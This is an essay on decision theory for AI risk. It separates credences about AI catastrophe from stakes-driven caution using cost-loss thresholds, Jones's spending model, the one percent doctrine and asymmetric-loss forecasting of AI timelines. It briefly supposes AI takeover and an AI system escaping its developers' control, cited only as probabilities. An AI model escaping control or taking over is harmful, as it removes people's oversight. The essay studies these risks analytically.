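# Probability Estimates and Stakes-Driven Caution in Judging AI Risk

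## What is the difference between how likely a catastrophe is and how careful to be?

People judge how likely a disaster is from the evidence. How much they should do about it depends on that likelihood, and also on how bad the disaster would be, how well the precautions work and what people would have to give up to take them. Some researchers think artificial intelligence could end human control of the world or human life altogether. People arguing about AI often fail to separate the two judgements, which makes it hard to tell what they disagree about.

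In a lecture in Toronto on 10 November 2026, Paul Christiano distinguished how likely a catastrophe is from how careful to be. He ended the talk, "Staying in control of self-improving AI" (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*), by telling the audience that, whether they put the probability at 5%, 50% or 90%, the danger was "credible and plausible enough that it is something we need to be prepared for" (Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Christiano co-created reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He also founded the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of the OpenAI nonprofit in September (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

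Christiano had already given an estimate the night before. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. In his closing remark, he was telling listeners who find that far too gloomy that they still have reason to prepare.

That seems right about the direction but less right about the amount. Someone who puts the odds of catastrophe at 90% should accept measures that someone who puts them at 5% might reasonably refuse. Henry is about right that the odds should determine how much to spend but need not determine which direction to take. Even the choice of direction requires some probability, though. "Credible and plausible enough" is already a judgement of likelihood, and the advice would fail if the odds were one in a trillion.

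### From evidence to a decision

A *credence* is the probability a person gives a claim on the evidence they have. A woman whose credence in rain tomorrow is 10% would be about as surprised by rain as by drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. She may have started from a *base rate*, which is how often that kind of event has happened in the past. If it rained on this date in 3 of the last 30 years, the base rate is 10%. Dark clouds at breakfast would give her reason to raise her credence, as would a prediction of rain from a forecast or from a neighbour who is usually right about the weather. She may take all of this into account because it bears on whether it will rain, but not the price of the hats at her daughter's wedding, which has no bearing on it.

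The stakes can properly affect a probability estimate in two ways. First, they can affect how long to keep looking for evidence. The mother of the bride may check forecasts all week, while someone going for a walk glances out of the window. Second, severity can change the probability itself, because people guard harder against failures they dread, which makes some of those failures rarer. A careful estimate takes that into account. In neither case is the badness of the outcome a reason to think it more likely.

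This matters a good deal with AI because the danger depends on what people do about it. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers push ahead without precautions that would slow them down. Both figures are credences, and they differ because they are based on different assumptions about what developers do. The same applies to p(doom), the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. A commenter on *Doom as a bad method not a utopia trade off* says people should not discuss p(doom) without assuming something about how developers build AGI, meaning AI with general abilities like a human's. A credence should therefore include a forecast of how careful people *will* be, but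 not an opinion about how careful they *should* be.

The next quantity is the *stated probability*, the number a person reports to others. The speaker may round it or give a range, but should not change it to get a reaction. The speaker also has to say what it is a probability of. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several things people may mean by the term, among them that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and that we die shortly after AGI arrives, if it does. Two speakers with identical beliefs could report very different numbers because they are answering different questions.

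Listeners can sometimes catch that by checking *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If it rains on about 10 of the 100 days for which a forecaster said 10%, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level, though a single wet day proves very little. Estimates of human extinction can't be checked this way because there is no series of cases to count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, notes that cybercrime has precedents that can partly anchor an estimate. Misalignment, where AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, has no historical base rate, which makes subjective estimates especially hard to calibrate. Readers of a probability for AI catastrophe therefore rely heavily on the speaker's honesty.

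Values come in at the last step, the decision. A *loss function* is a rule that assigns a number to how bad each possible error or outcome would be, and two people can have quite different ones. Suppose both put the chance of rain at 10%. One is planning a walk, would pay \$1 to avoid carrying an umbrella, and counts a soaking as a \$5 loss. The other is planning an outdoor wedding, can hire a marquee for \$2,000, and would lose \$40,000 if it rained without one. Their *expected loss* is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Without the umbrella, the walker's expected loss is 0.10 × \$5, or 50 cents, which is less than the \$1 the walker would pay to avoid carrying it, so the walker leaves it at home. Without the marquee, the expected loss is 0.10 × \$40,000, or \$4,000, which is twice the price of hiring one, so the marquee is worth hiring.

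Both have the same information about the weather, so the wedding planner is more careful without being more pessimistic. The probability still matters. If it were 3%, the expected loss would fall to \$1,200, which is less than the price of the marquee, so the marquee wouldn't be worth the money. The planner's decision threshold is 5%, where the expected loss equals that price.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the same relation for a catastrophe, counting only the losses that follow if it happens:

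expected loss = probability of the catastrophe × average loss if it happens

People can agree on the first factor and disagree widely about the second. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the equation contains no agreed value for humanity's future, so anyone who fills in that term has to make explicit choices about values. They also don't think every imaginable scenario deserves the same priority just because the stakes are enormous. The quality of the evidence still matters, and so does what else the effort could have achieved.

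Training an AI model to decide well also requires separating the estimate of probability from the weighing of stakes. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) instructs the model to think about the evidence when it states a belief, and to form a probability before considering costs and payoffs when it makes a decision. In one worked example, the model can either pay 50 for certain or run a 20% risk of losing 300. The expected loss from running the risk is 60, so the model should pay, even though there is an 80% chance that the loss won't happen.

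There are two ways to get a warning wrong. A *miss* is a failure to warn of an event that happens, such as a smoke alarm staying silent during a fire. A *false alarm* is a warning of an event that doesn't happen, such as the alarm going off over burnt toast. A maker who sets the alarm to react to a wisp of smoke accepts many false alarms in order to avoid a miss. When that alarm goes off, a sensible household checks for a fire but doesn't conclude that the house is probably burning.

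Expected loss is also not enough to decide how careful to be, because a precaution may not work. A marquee that leaks is not worth \$2,000, however likely rain is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports how experts ranked risks by perceived danger, and cautions that such a ranking is not a cost-benefit analysis. A catastrophic risk that nobody knows how to reduce may call for a different response from a moderate risk with an easy fix.

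### Two ways of blurring the steps

One mistake is to conclude that a catastrophe is likely because it would be terrible. *Cutting AI safety down to size* describes from personal experience how thinking about AI capabilities every day can easily make someone more and more scared, and convinced that doom is almost certain and coming soon. It suggests that the stakes of AI safety may have been inflating unchecked. Some of that conviction could be justified, since a person who follows the field daily also sees more evidence. But then they should be able to name the evidence, and their fear should not raise their estimate further.

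The same writer shows that the case for caution can do without the inflation. A 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe, on this view, is more than enough reason to try to get AI paused. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, likewise argues from the stakes, holding that the cost of regulating AI too much is minuscule beside the cost of regulating it too little. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will put a higher price on delay and may reject her comparison. That is a quarrel about losses, and it is happening at the step where losses belong. (Her argument still needs *some* probability of disaster behind it, as Christiano's did.)

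Even when a low probability of catastrophe is enough to justify caution, people are tempted to give a higher one, partly because audiences dismiss low estimates. A speaker whose listeners won't act on 2% has a reason to say 20%. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* recalls that estimates tended to rise after people had widely dismissed an older style of argument, in which even a tiny probability mattered because the number of future humans was so vast. This is one person's impression, and the commenter grants that AI was also changing at the time, which could fully explain the rise.

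The opposite mistake is to conclude that a risk can be ignored because it is unlikely. For example, an official might hear that there is a 2% chance of an AI system escaping its developers' control and drop the item from the agenda without asking how much harm an escape would do or what it would take to prevent one. The official may be right about the 2%, but a precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely event, which is why people install fire extinguishers without expecting a fire that year.

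Published arguments are seldom so crude, but some leave out the same step in milder ways. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges disputes the claim that sufficiently advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, so the only rational response is to ban it for a long time or forever. Gyges first argues that the premise is wrong and that the conclusion is therefore wrong too. Refuting the premise removes that argument for a ban, but it doesn't settle whether a ban would be justified at a probability of, say, 10%. That depends on how the ban's downsides compare with the expected loss. Gyges takes the danger seriously and wants people to mitigate AI risk much as they mitigate the risks of other sciences. That may well be the right policy, but it doesn't follow from the low probability alone.

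### What the confusion costs

Suppose two advisers disagree about releasing a new AI model. One wants a delay and puts the chance of a disaster at 20%; the other wants to go ahead and puts it at 2%. If they believe those numbers, they should compare evidence, and a good test result might bring them closer. But perhaps both privately believe 5%, and each has changed the number to support a recommendation they had already made. Then no test result will help, and they will spend the meeting arguing about the chance of a disaster when they actually disagree about how much a delay is worth.

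More data would not settle some disputes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* found one over whether the firms that provide AI infrastructure should bear responsibility for risks that arise when many AI systems interact. The answer depends largely on how one weighs direct causes against remote ones. Disagreement about the odds of catastrophe ought to be about facts, and it is wide. In a survey that *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses for comparison, the middle 90% of 1,321 AI researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. The numbers alone don't show how much of that spread comes from disagreement about facts.

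Confusing likelihood with caution also misleads everyone else who uses the estimate. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 10% but announces 30% out of concern for the wedding. The wedding planner hires the marquee, but would have done so at 10% too. The walker calculates an expected loss of \$1.50 and carries an umbrella that wasn't worth carrying. For a farmer, irrigating costs \$100, and a dry day without it costs \$120 in damaged crops. The forecaster's real estimate implies a 90% chance of a dry day and an expected loss of \$108, so the farmer should irrigate. The announced figure lowers the expected loss to \$84, so the forecaster's caution about the wedding leads the farmer to leave the crops at risk.

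Even the wedding planner can be harmed by an inflated probability if she allows for the stakes again. Multiplying the \$40,000 by 30% gives \$12,000, so she could pay three times what the protection is worth. A government makes the same error if it accepts an inflated probability of AI catastrophe and then adds its own caution for the stakes. A hospital deciding whether to wait for a safer diagnostic system is more like the farmer, since waiting may harm patients. Neither the government nor the hospital can correct the estimate without knowing how much the forecaster inflated it. A forecaster who says "10%, and in your place I would hire the marquee" gives the planner the same advice and also gives the farmer a usable probability.

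## How much caution do high stakes justify at a given probability?

The wedding planner's 5% threshold holds only if the marquee keeps out all the rain. Few precautions work that well. A safety test catches only some dangerous AI models, and a treaty slows down only the countries that comply with it.

Call the probability of the catastrophe p, the loss if it happens L, the cost of the precaution C, and the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes r. Someone who does nothing faces an expected loss of pL. Someone who takes the precaution pays C for certain and still faces whatever risk is left, which makes C + p(1 − r)L in total. The second sum is smaller when C < prL. Dividing both sides by rL gives the condition for taking the precaution:

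p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a leaky marquee would prevent only half the damage, the planner's threshold rises from 5% to 10%, because the \$2,000 would prevent a loss of \$20,000 instead of \$40,000. A more expensive wedding raises L and lowers the threshold.

Meteorologists had a model for deciding when a risk justifies a precaution long before anyone applied it to AI. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this "cost-loss model" to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. Jack Thompson developed it at the US Weather Bureau in 1952, and again with Glenn Brier in 1955, in papers that Glahn (2004) calls landmarks. Carter's *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972) gives Thompson and Brier's rule for a precaution that works completely. If the precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, a user should protect when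 the probability p is above C/L, not protect when it is below, and do either when they are equal. Richardson extends the rule to partial protection by dividing C by rL, the part of the loss that the precaution can prevent.

The ratio of cost to loss varies a good deal between trades. Richardson collects published estimates, including 2–5% for orchardists, from a 1977 paper by Allan Murphy, and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. If a reliable forecast gives a 6% chance of harmful weather, the orchardist should protect the trees, but the road crew should not grit the roads.

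A forecaster who announces only "frost" or "no frost" prevents orchardists from choosing the probability at which they act. Carter points out that forecasting whichever outcome is likelier assumes everyone's threshold is 50%. Richardson measured the effect using forecasts of rain five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. A yes-or-no forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 30% up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but it gave no benefit to users with ratios below 20% or above 60%. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users because each could act at their own threshold. Similarly, an expert who says only that AI "is" or "is not" an existential threat prevents members of the public from applying their own thresholds.

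### Two people and three precautions

Suppose a precaution costs 1 (in billions of dollars, say) and halves the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 200. The threshold is 1/(0.5 × 200), or 1%. Now take two people, one who puts the risk at 3% and one who puts it at 0.38%. Those were the median answers of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records when a 2022 tournament asked about human extinction from AI by 2100. The first should take the precaution and the second shouldn't. Changing the loss or the cost gives different results:

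| Cost | Loss | Threshold | Person at 3% | Person at 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1% | acts | does not act |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.2% | acts | acts |
| 10 | 200 | 10% | does not act | does not act |

Their estimates differ about eightfold, but they do the same thing in two of the three cases. They disagree about what to do only when the threshold falls between their estimates.

People therefore don't need to agree closely about p to support a cheap precaution. Both of these people should support a measure with a threshold of 0.1%, and so should someone who puts the risk at 50%. If the measure cost a hundred times as much for the same protection, its threshold would be 10%, and its advocates would have to persuade the first two people that the risk is far higher than they think.

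A drastic measure is justified only if it is better than cheaper measures as well as better than doing nothing. Suppose a ban costs 10 and removes 90% of the risk of losing 200. Compared with doing nothing, the ban is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 10/180, or 5.6%. Compared with the precaution that costs 1 and removes half the risk, the ban costs 9 more and removes a further 40% of the original risk, so the threshold is 9/80, or about 11%. Someone who estimates the probability at 8% and compares the ban only with doing nothing will choose the ban, although the cheaper precaution would serve them better.

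An orchardist faces frost every spring, so a rule that minimises average expense pays off over the years. Nobody can average over repeated extinctions, and it is hard to put a price on one. Richardson avoids the need for a price by giving the best outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, then asking people to choose between a guaranteed intermediate outcome and a gamble between the two extremes. For example, suppose a ten-year pause in AI development would remove the risk completely. If someone would be indifferent between accepting the pause and continuing without it at a 4% probability of catastrophe, then 4% is their threshold for a pause, whether they think the actual risk is 1% or 40%. The threshold describes a preference, so it can guide a decision that comes only once, but it can't improve the estimate of p.

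### Lives and budgets

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, although he was less worried about extinction than its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, and unsure how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, he argues that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, so the work is surely worth doing.

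Multiplying 0.001 by a little over eight billion people gives about eight million expected lives saved, but this assumes that mathematicians cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, such as from 3% to 2.9%. If they removed a thousandth of a 3% risk instead, they would save about 250,000 expected lives. That would still be an excellent result for a few careers, so Gowers's conclusion probably still holds. However, the tenth of a point is an assumption about what mathematicians can achieve, and it becomes more ambitious as the risk gets lower. At 3% they would have to remove a thirtieth of the danger, and at 0.38% more than a quarter of it.

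In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly \$10 million at which US agencies value a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth \$100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doubts that 4% was ideal.

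How much to spend depends on how much risk the money removes, as well as on willingness to pay. Jones's baseline assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each further dollar removes less than the last. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Jones gives no weight to future generations, so his large estimates don't depend on counting trillions of people not yet born.

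Under those assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which for the United States would be nearly \$5 trillion a year. This would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if it is 2%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

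Jones then ran 10 million simulations that drew the uncertain quantities from ranges, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was too low or the spending too ineffective to justify any spending. It is also zero in the baseline model when the risk is 0.1%. By Jones's equation, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24%, so the people who put the risk at 3% and 0.38% would both spend something. If their figures were risks over Jones's ten-year period, the first would spend about 27% of GDP and the second about 5%.

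The weak point is how effective the spending would be. Nobody has tried to spend \$5 trillion a year on AI safety, and Jones has no data on what it would buy. He told Gilson (2026) that he can't give the exact figure but that it is far bigger than current spending. In slides from August 2025, Jones says it is straightforward to justify a third of 1% of GDP, or \$100 billion a year. That claim is easier to accept, since the first \$100 billion would presumably go to the most promising work. Neither figure is evidence that AI is dangerous, because Jones assumed a level of risk and calculated the spending from it.

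### What too much precaution costs

Jones counts the cost of safety as consumption that people give up, but caution also has downsides that are harder to see. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues' RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), examines the common argument that governments should plan for AGI to arrive soon because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. This is a claim about asymmetric loss, meaning that an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other.

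The case for preparing early is that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, developers may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff and ways to test AI systems, both of which it could use anyway.

Sarma and colleagues weigh the asymmetry argument against what preparation displaces. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't be spent on present problems. Rules that a large company can afford to follow may shut out a start-up, and restrictions on AI tools may also hinder people who use them for defence. Some research never happens, and nobody can count the innovations lost as a result. Such losses are diffuse and slow to appear, so decision-makers easily give them too little weight beside a vivid disaster. They warn that the asymmetry argument,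 taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

In terms of the threshold rule, that happens when someone argues from a large L and leaves out the other terms. A large L lowers the threshold, but a large C raises it, and a precaution that barely works can have a high threshold even when L is large. The RAND report makes a related criticism of forecasts. An official who is told that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any particular action would change that chance, and needs to know r as well as p.

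Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with actions that are useful in any scenario, such as building up the government's own expertise and its ability to evaluate AI systems. This is sound, because if a measure's benefits at least cover its cost even without a catastrophe, its net cost in the formula is zero or less, and so is its threshold. They argue that aggressive near-term safety requirements, by contrast, make sense only if AGI is close.

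RAND's advice that planners focus on plausible and serious scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities is less convincing. Drawing up a plan costs little, so a rough estimate of the probability is enough, but carrying out an expensive plan before the event requires a better estimate. RAND also advises that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability does much more harm than testing for it too early. That is a reasonable way to set a budget, but an official who repeated the assumption as a forecast would be presenting a precaution as evidence of when the capability will arrive.

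### Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting. Often people can also wait and learn more, which is especially valuable when one of the options can't be undone.

Suppose that releasing an AI system would bring benefits worth 15, with a 5% chance of an irreversible loss of 200. The expected gain from releasing it now is 15 − 10, or 5, so releasing it is better than shelving it for good. But suppose a year's delay would reduce the benefit to 13 and give researchers time to find out for certain whether the system is dangerous. The developer would then release the system if they cleared it, which has a 95% chance of happening, and otherwise shelve it and gain nothing. The expected gain from waiting is 0.95 × 13, or about 12.4, so waiting is better than releasing now.

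If the developer could recall the system at the first sign of trouble, the loss might be only 10. Releasing it immediately would then be worth 14.5, and delay would be a mistake, even though the probability of trouble is 5% in both cases. Delay would also be a mistake if nobody learned anything from a year of research, because the developer would give up 2 and face the same risk afterward. People who call for a pause therefore need to say what they expect to learn or build during it.

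Jones cites a 2024 paper in which Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a similar result for transformative technologies in general. They find that when the harm would be irreversible, it can be best to adopt the technology later. The same reasoning sometimes favours delaying a precaution, for instance when a law would be expensive and hard to repeal, but only if the government can still act in time. Sarma and colleagues think economic policy can mostly respond to job losses as they appear, but they want governments to set up retraining and better unemployment insurance in advance because those take years to build.

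Irreversibility also affects which probability belongs in the calculation. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish recoverable disasters from extinction and other permanent losses, and they ask for a separate argument at each step from the first failure to the permanent outcome. A permanent loss has a higher L than a recoverable one, but it is less likely than "a serious AI disaster", which includes recoverable cases. Multiplying the probability of any serious disaster by the loss from extinction therefore overstates the expected loss.

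### Rules that lean towards safety

Minimising expected loss treats a certain loss of 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100 as equally bad. Many people are risk-averse and would rather take the certain loss. Richardson shows that risk aversion lowers the probability threshold for paying for protection below the simple cost-loss ratio.

The risk worth accepting can depend heavily on how people value extra income and longer lives, even when the evidence about AI's danger stays the same. Jones's slides summarise an earlier thought experiment in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. Under a standard assumption about how much people value extra income (logarithmic utility), people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If the value of extra income falls faster as people get richer, which is how economists model greater risk aversion, the limit drops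 to 2% or less. But if AI also halves death rates by curing diseases, even the more risk-averse should accept a risk of about 25%.

Other rules don't use p. *Minimax regret* compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight and picks the one whose largest regret is smallest. For the precaution that costs 10 and halves a loss of 200, the largest regret is 10 for someone who buys it and sees no catastrophe, and 90 for someone who skips it and loses 200 instead of 110. Minimax regret therefore leads to buying the precaution, although minimizing expected loss would lead both the person at 3% and the person at 0.38% to skip it. With two choices and two possible outcomes, minimax regret always gives the same answer as setting p at 50%.

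A *worst-case rule* compares choices only by their worst results, here 110 against 200, so it favours any precaution that costs less than it would save in a catastrophe. That is the same as setting p at 100%. Someone who follows either rule has chosen to act without using the catastrophe's probability, so the 50% or 100% is not an estimate of it. This is defensible if they have no idea what the probability is, but wasteful if they do. They still need some sense of likelihood to decide which catastrophes to consider, because it is always possible to imagine a worse one.

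Carter measured the cost of such caution. A small firm might not survive a run of losses, so he tested a strategy that protects more often than is optimal in the long run. For five-hour forecasts of cloud height at Seattle, the optimal strategy cost aircraft operators 10.3% of the losses they could have prevented, and the cautious one cost 11.2%, which may be a fair price for staying in business. Under a cruder "play it safe" rule, operators acted as if the weather would be one category worse than forecast. This cost 13.2%, more than any other strategy he tried.

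*Precautionary principles* come in weaker and stronger forms. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment, contains a weak form, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The threshold rule already implies this, since it can justify action against a risk of only 3%. Stronger forms put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. For example, a regulator might block an AI model until its developer shows that the chance of disaster is below 1%. This requirement determines who has to produce the evidence and what happens if nobody does. If the developer fails to show that the risk is below 1%, the regulator can refuse permission, but it has not learned that the risk is above 1%.

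### The one percent doctrine

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda's leaders. According to Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty in its response. He added that this was about response, not analysis. Cheney was therefore not claiming that the weapon was likely, and to that extent he separated judging the threat's probability from deciding how to respond.

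Cheney's answer to the second question is still wrong. Suppose an attack would cost 1,000 and a precaution would halve the risk of it. At a probability of 1%, the precaution is worth taking if it costs less than 5, which might cover a thorough investigation and perhaps extensive diplomacy. Treating the 1% as a certainty raises the limit to 500. Cheney's test therefore justifies measures costing between 5 and 500 that the threshold rule rejects, and these can include expensive measures such as war.

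Jones also thinks a 1% probability is enough to justify large-scale action, as he told Gilson, but he multiplies the stakes by that probability. His figure of \$100,000 per person is 1% of the \$10 million value of a life. Under Cheney's rule, the figure would be the full \$10 million, which is more than a century of GDP per head.

The doctrine also makes evidence of little use to officials, because the response stays the same even if an investigation lowers the probability from 60% to 2%. It also leads to contradictions whenever the response has dangers of its own. If an invasion had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, the government would have to treat that war as certain too. Someone who applied the doctrine to AI would have to pause development because of a 1% chance of catastrophe, but would also have to refuse the pause if there was a 1% chance that it would let a more reckless developer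 develop the technology first.

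## Should forecasters shade their numbers when one kind of error costs more?

Forecasters can reasonably shade a *point forecast*, which is a single value, such as a date or an amount, given in place of a full range of probabilities. If an error in one direction is worse, the most useful single value is usually on the safer side of the middle of the range. A probability should stay where the evidence puts it, because the people who use it can allow for the harm from each kind of error themselves.

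### Choosing one date

Suppose a government wants defences in place before AI systems gain some dangerous capability. Its analysts expect the capability in 10 years, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 years. If the possible arrival times follow a bell curve (a *normal distribution*), there is about a two-thirds chance that the capability arrives between 7 and 13 years from now. Each year that the defences are late is four times as bad as each year that they stand idle. What date should the government aim for?

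Call the target date d, the cost of each idle year u and the cost of each late year v. Let F(d) be the probability that the capability arrives by d. Now imagine moving the target slightly later. If the capability arrives before d, which has probability F(d), the defences are later still, at a cost of v per year. If it arrives after d, which has probability 1 − F(d), the government saves idle time worth u per year. It should keep moving the target until the expected cost equals the expected saving:

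v × F(d) = u × (1 − F(d)), so F(d) = u / (u + v)

With u = 1 and v = 4, F(d) is 1/5, so the best target is the 20% *quantile*, the date by which the capability has a 20% chance of arriving. In a normal distribution, that date is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so here it is 10 − 0.84 × 3, or about year 7.5. Aiming for year 7.5 has an expected loss equivalent to 4.2 idle years, compared with 6.0 for year 10.

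If the analysts are less sure and the standard deviation is 6 years, the best target moves to about 5 years, even though they still expect the capability in 10. The government prepares earlier because a wider range includes more very early dates, and being unprepared for those would do the most harm.

Statisticians usually assumed that the cost of an error grows with its square and is the same in both directions. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted 2001), the economist Clive Granger called this assumption unrealistic for economics and management. As a practical fix, he suggested adding a constant to the forecast. Christoffersen and Diebold showed in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (1997) that a constant isn't enough when the uncertainty changes. The best forecast is biased, meaning that its errors lean one way on average, and the right amount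 of bias generally depends on how uncertain the forecaster is at the time.

A fixed adjustment can be worse than none. Suppose the government always aims 2.5 years early, and better evidence then cuts the standard deviation to 1 year. The expected loss is now 2.5 with the fixed adjustment, compared with 2.0 with no adjustment. The best adjustment is now about ten months, which has an expected loss of 1.4.

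### When lateness gets worse and worse

The example assumes that the fifth year of lateness does no more harm than the first. That may be wrong if, say, attackers use each year to build on what they gained the year before. Economists often model such costs with *linex* loss, short for linear-exponential:

loss = k × (exp(ax) − ax − 1)

Here x is the actual outcome minus the forecast, k is a positive number that sets the overall scale, and exp(ax) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power ax. The number a sets how lopsided the loss is, and in which direction. When a is positive, the loss grows exponentially if the outcome is above the forecast and roughly in a straight line if it is below. When a is negative, the reverse is true. For the government, a should be negative, because the more serious error is a capability that arrives before the target date, which makes x negative.

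To find the best forecast, call it f, set the derivative of the expected loss with respect to f to zero. This happens when the average of exp(ax) is 1. If the outcome is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that average is exp(a(μ − f) + a²σ²/2), which equals 1 when the expression in the outer brackets is zero. So:

f = μ + aσ²/2

Under linex, the best forecast is the mean plus a times half the variance (the square of the standard deviation). If a is −0.5 and the mean is 10 years, a standard deviation of 3 years gives a forecast of 10 − 0.25 × 9, or 7.75 years, close to the answer in the linear case. A standard deviation of 6 years gives 10 − 0.25 × 36, or 1 year. Doubling the standard deviation therefore quadruples the adjustment under linex, whereas it only doubled it under linear costs.

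A one-year deadline for something expected in ten should make the government check its assumptions. With a = −0.5, the loss from being five years late is about 5.5 times the loss from being five years early, and at ten years the ratio is about 35. The bell curve is also a poor fit. With a standard deviation of 6 years, it puts about 5% of the probability on dates that have already passed, and the exponential loss weights those impossible dates heavily. Christoffersen and Diebold note that the linex formula depends on the outcome being normal, while the quantile rule works for a distribution of any shape. The quantile rule is therefore safer for AI, where nobody knows the shape of the extremes.

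Actual forecasts of AI progress are lopsided. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) describes one by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. It forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. His median was 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. A planner who accepted this forecast and considered being late four times as bad as being early would aim for the date with a 20% chance of arrival before it, which falls in 2027 or 2028.

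RAND advises that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, which amounts to choosing a low quantile. Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society put somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than the raw probabilities would warrant. He worries that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than hedging against it. In both cases the caution belongs in the plan rather than the forecast. The 7.5-year target in the first example has an 80% chance of turning out too early, and the government should be able to say so without embarrassment.

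### Saying which number it is

Readers can easily mistake the 7.5-year target for the expected date, because people who ask for "a forecast" seldom say what they want. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how serious this problem can be. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value that averaged about 1. A "statistician", who knew how the values were generated, gave the true mean for each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05.

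The statistician was plainly the most skilled, and won when Gneiting scored the three by squared error. But the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error (the size of the miss), by 0.96 to 0.97, and won easily when Gneiting divided each miss by the actual value. The optimist won when he divided it by the forecast instead. The statistician lost on those measures because the best number to report depends on the scoring method, even when the forecaster's beliefs are the same. The mean is best for squared error, the median for absolute error, and a quantile for the lopsided linear penalty in the government's example. Gneiting also added a forecaster who knew the scoring method in advance and chose the best number for it. This forecaster matched the statistician on squared error and beat all three on the other measures.

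He therefore advises anyone who asks for a point forecast to say beforehand either how it will be scored or which summary they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile. If they name a summary, they should score the forecast by a method that suits it. Someone planning defences against AI could ask, "By what year is there a 20% chance of this capability?" An expert can answer that honestly without knowing the planner's costs.

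AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old *mode*, the most likely year, with new figures based on medians when they reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. His median for AGI moved from 2028, when the scenario came out in April 2025, to December 2030 by January 2026. That is a real delay, but measuring it from the old mode of 2027 adds a year that comes only from switching summaries. The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame, since it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

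Saying which summary statistic a forecast reports still leaves out a lot. Ord points out that most people would hear "4 years" as something like three to five, whereas Kokotajlo's range ran from about one year to more than twenty-five. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, concludes that forecasters generally need to supply the whole distribution, because the mean is the best forecast only in a very limited class of situations. People who weigh the two kinds of error differently can then each find the quantile that suits them.

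### Why a probability should stay put

For an event that either happens or doesn't, the probability specifies the whole distribution, so forecasters don't need to choose a summary for the user. The remaining problem is to give forecasters a reason to report what they believe.

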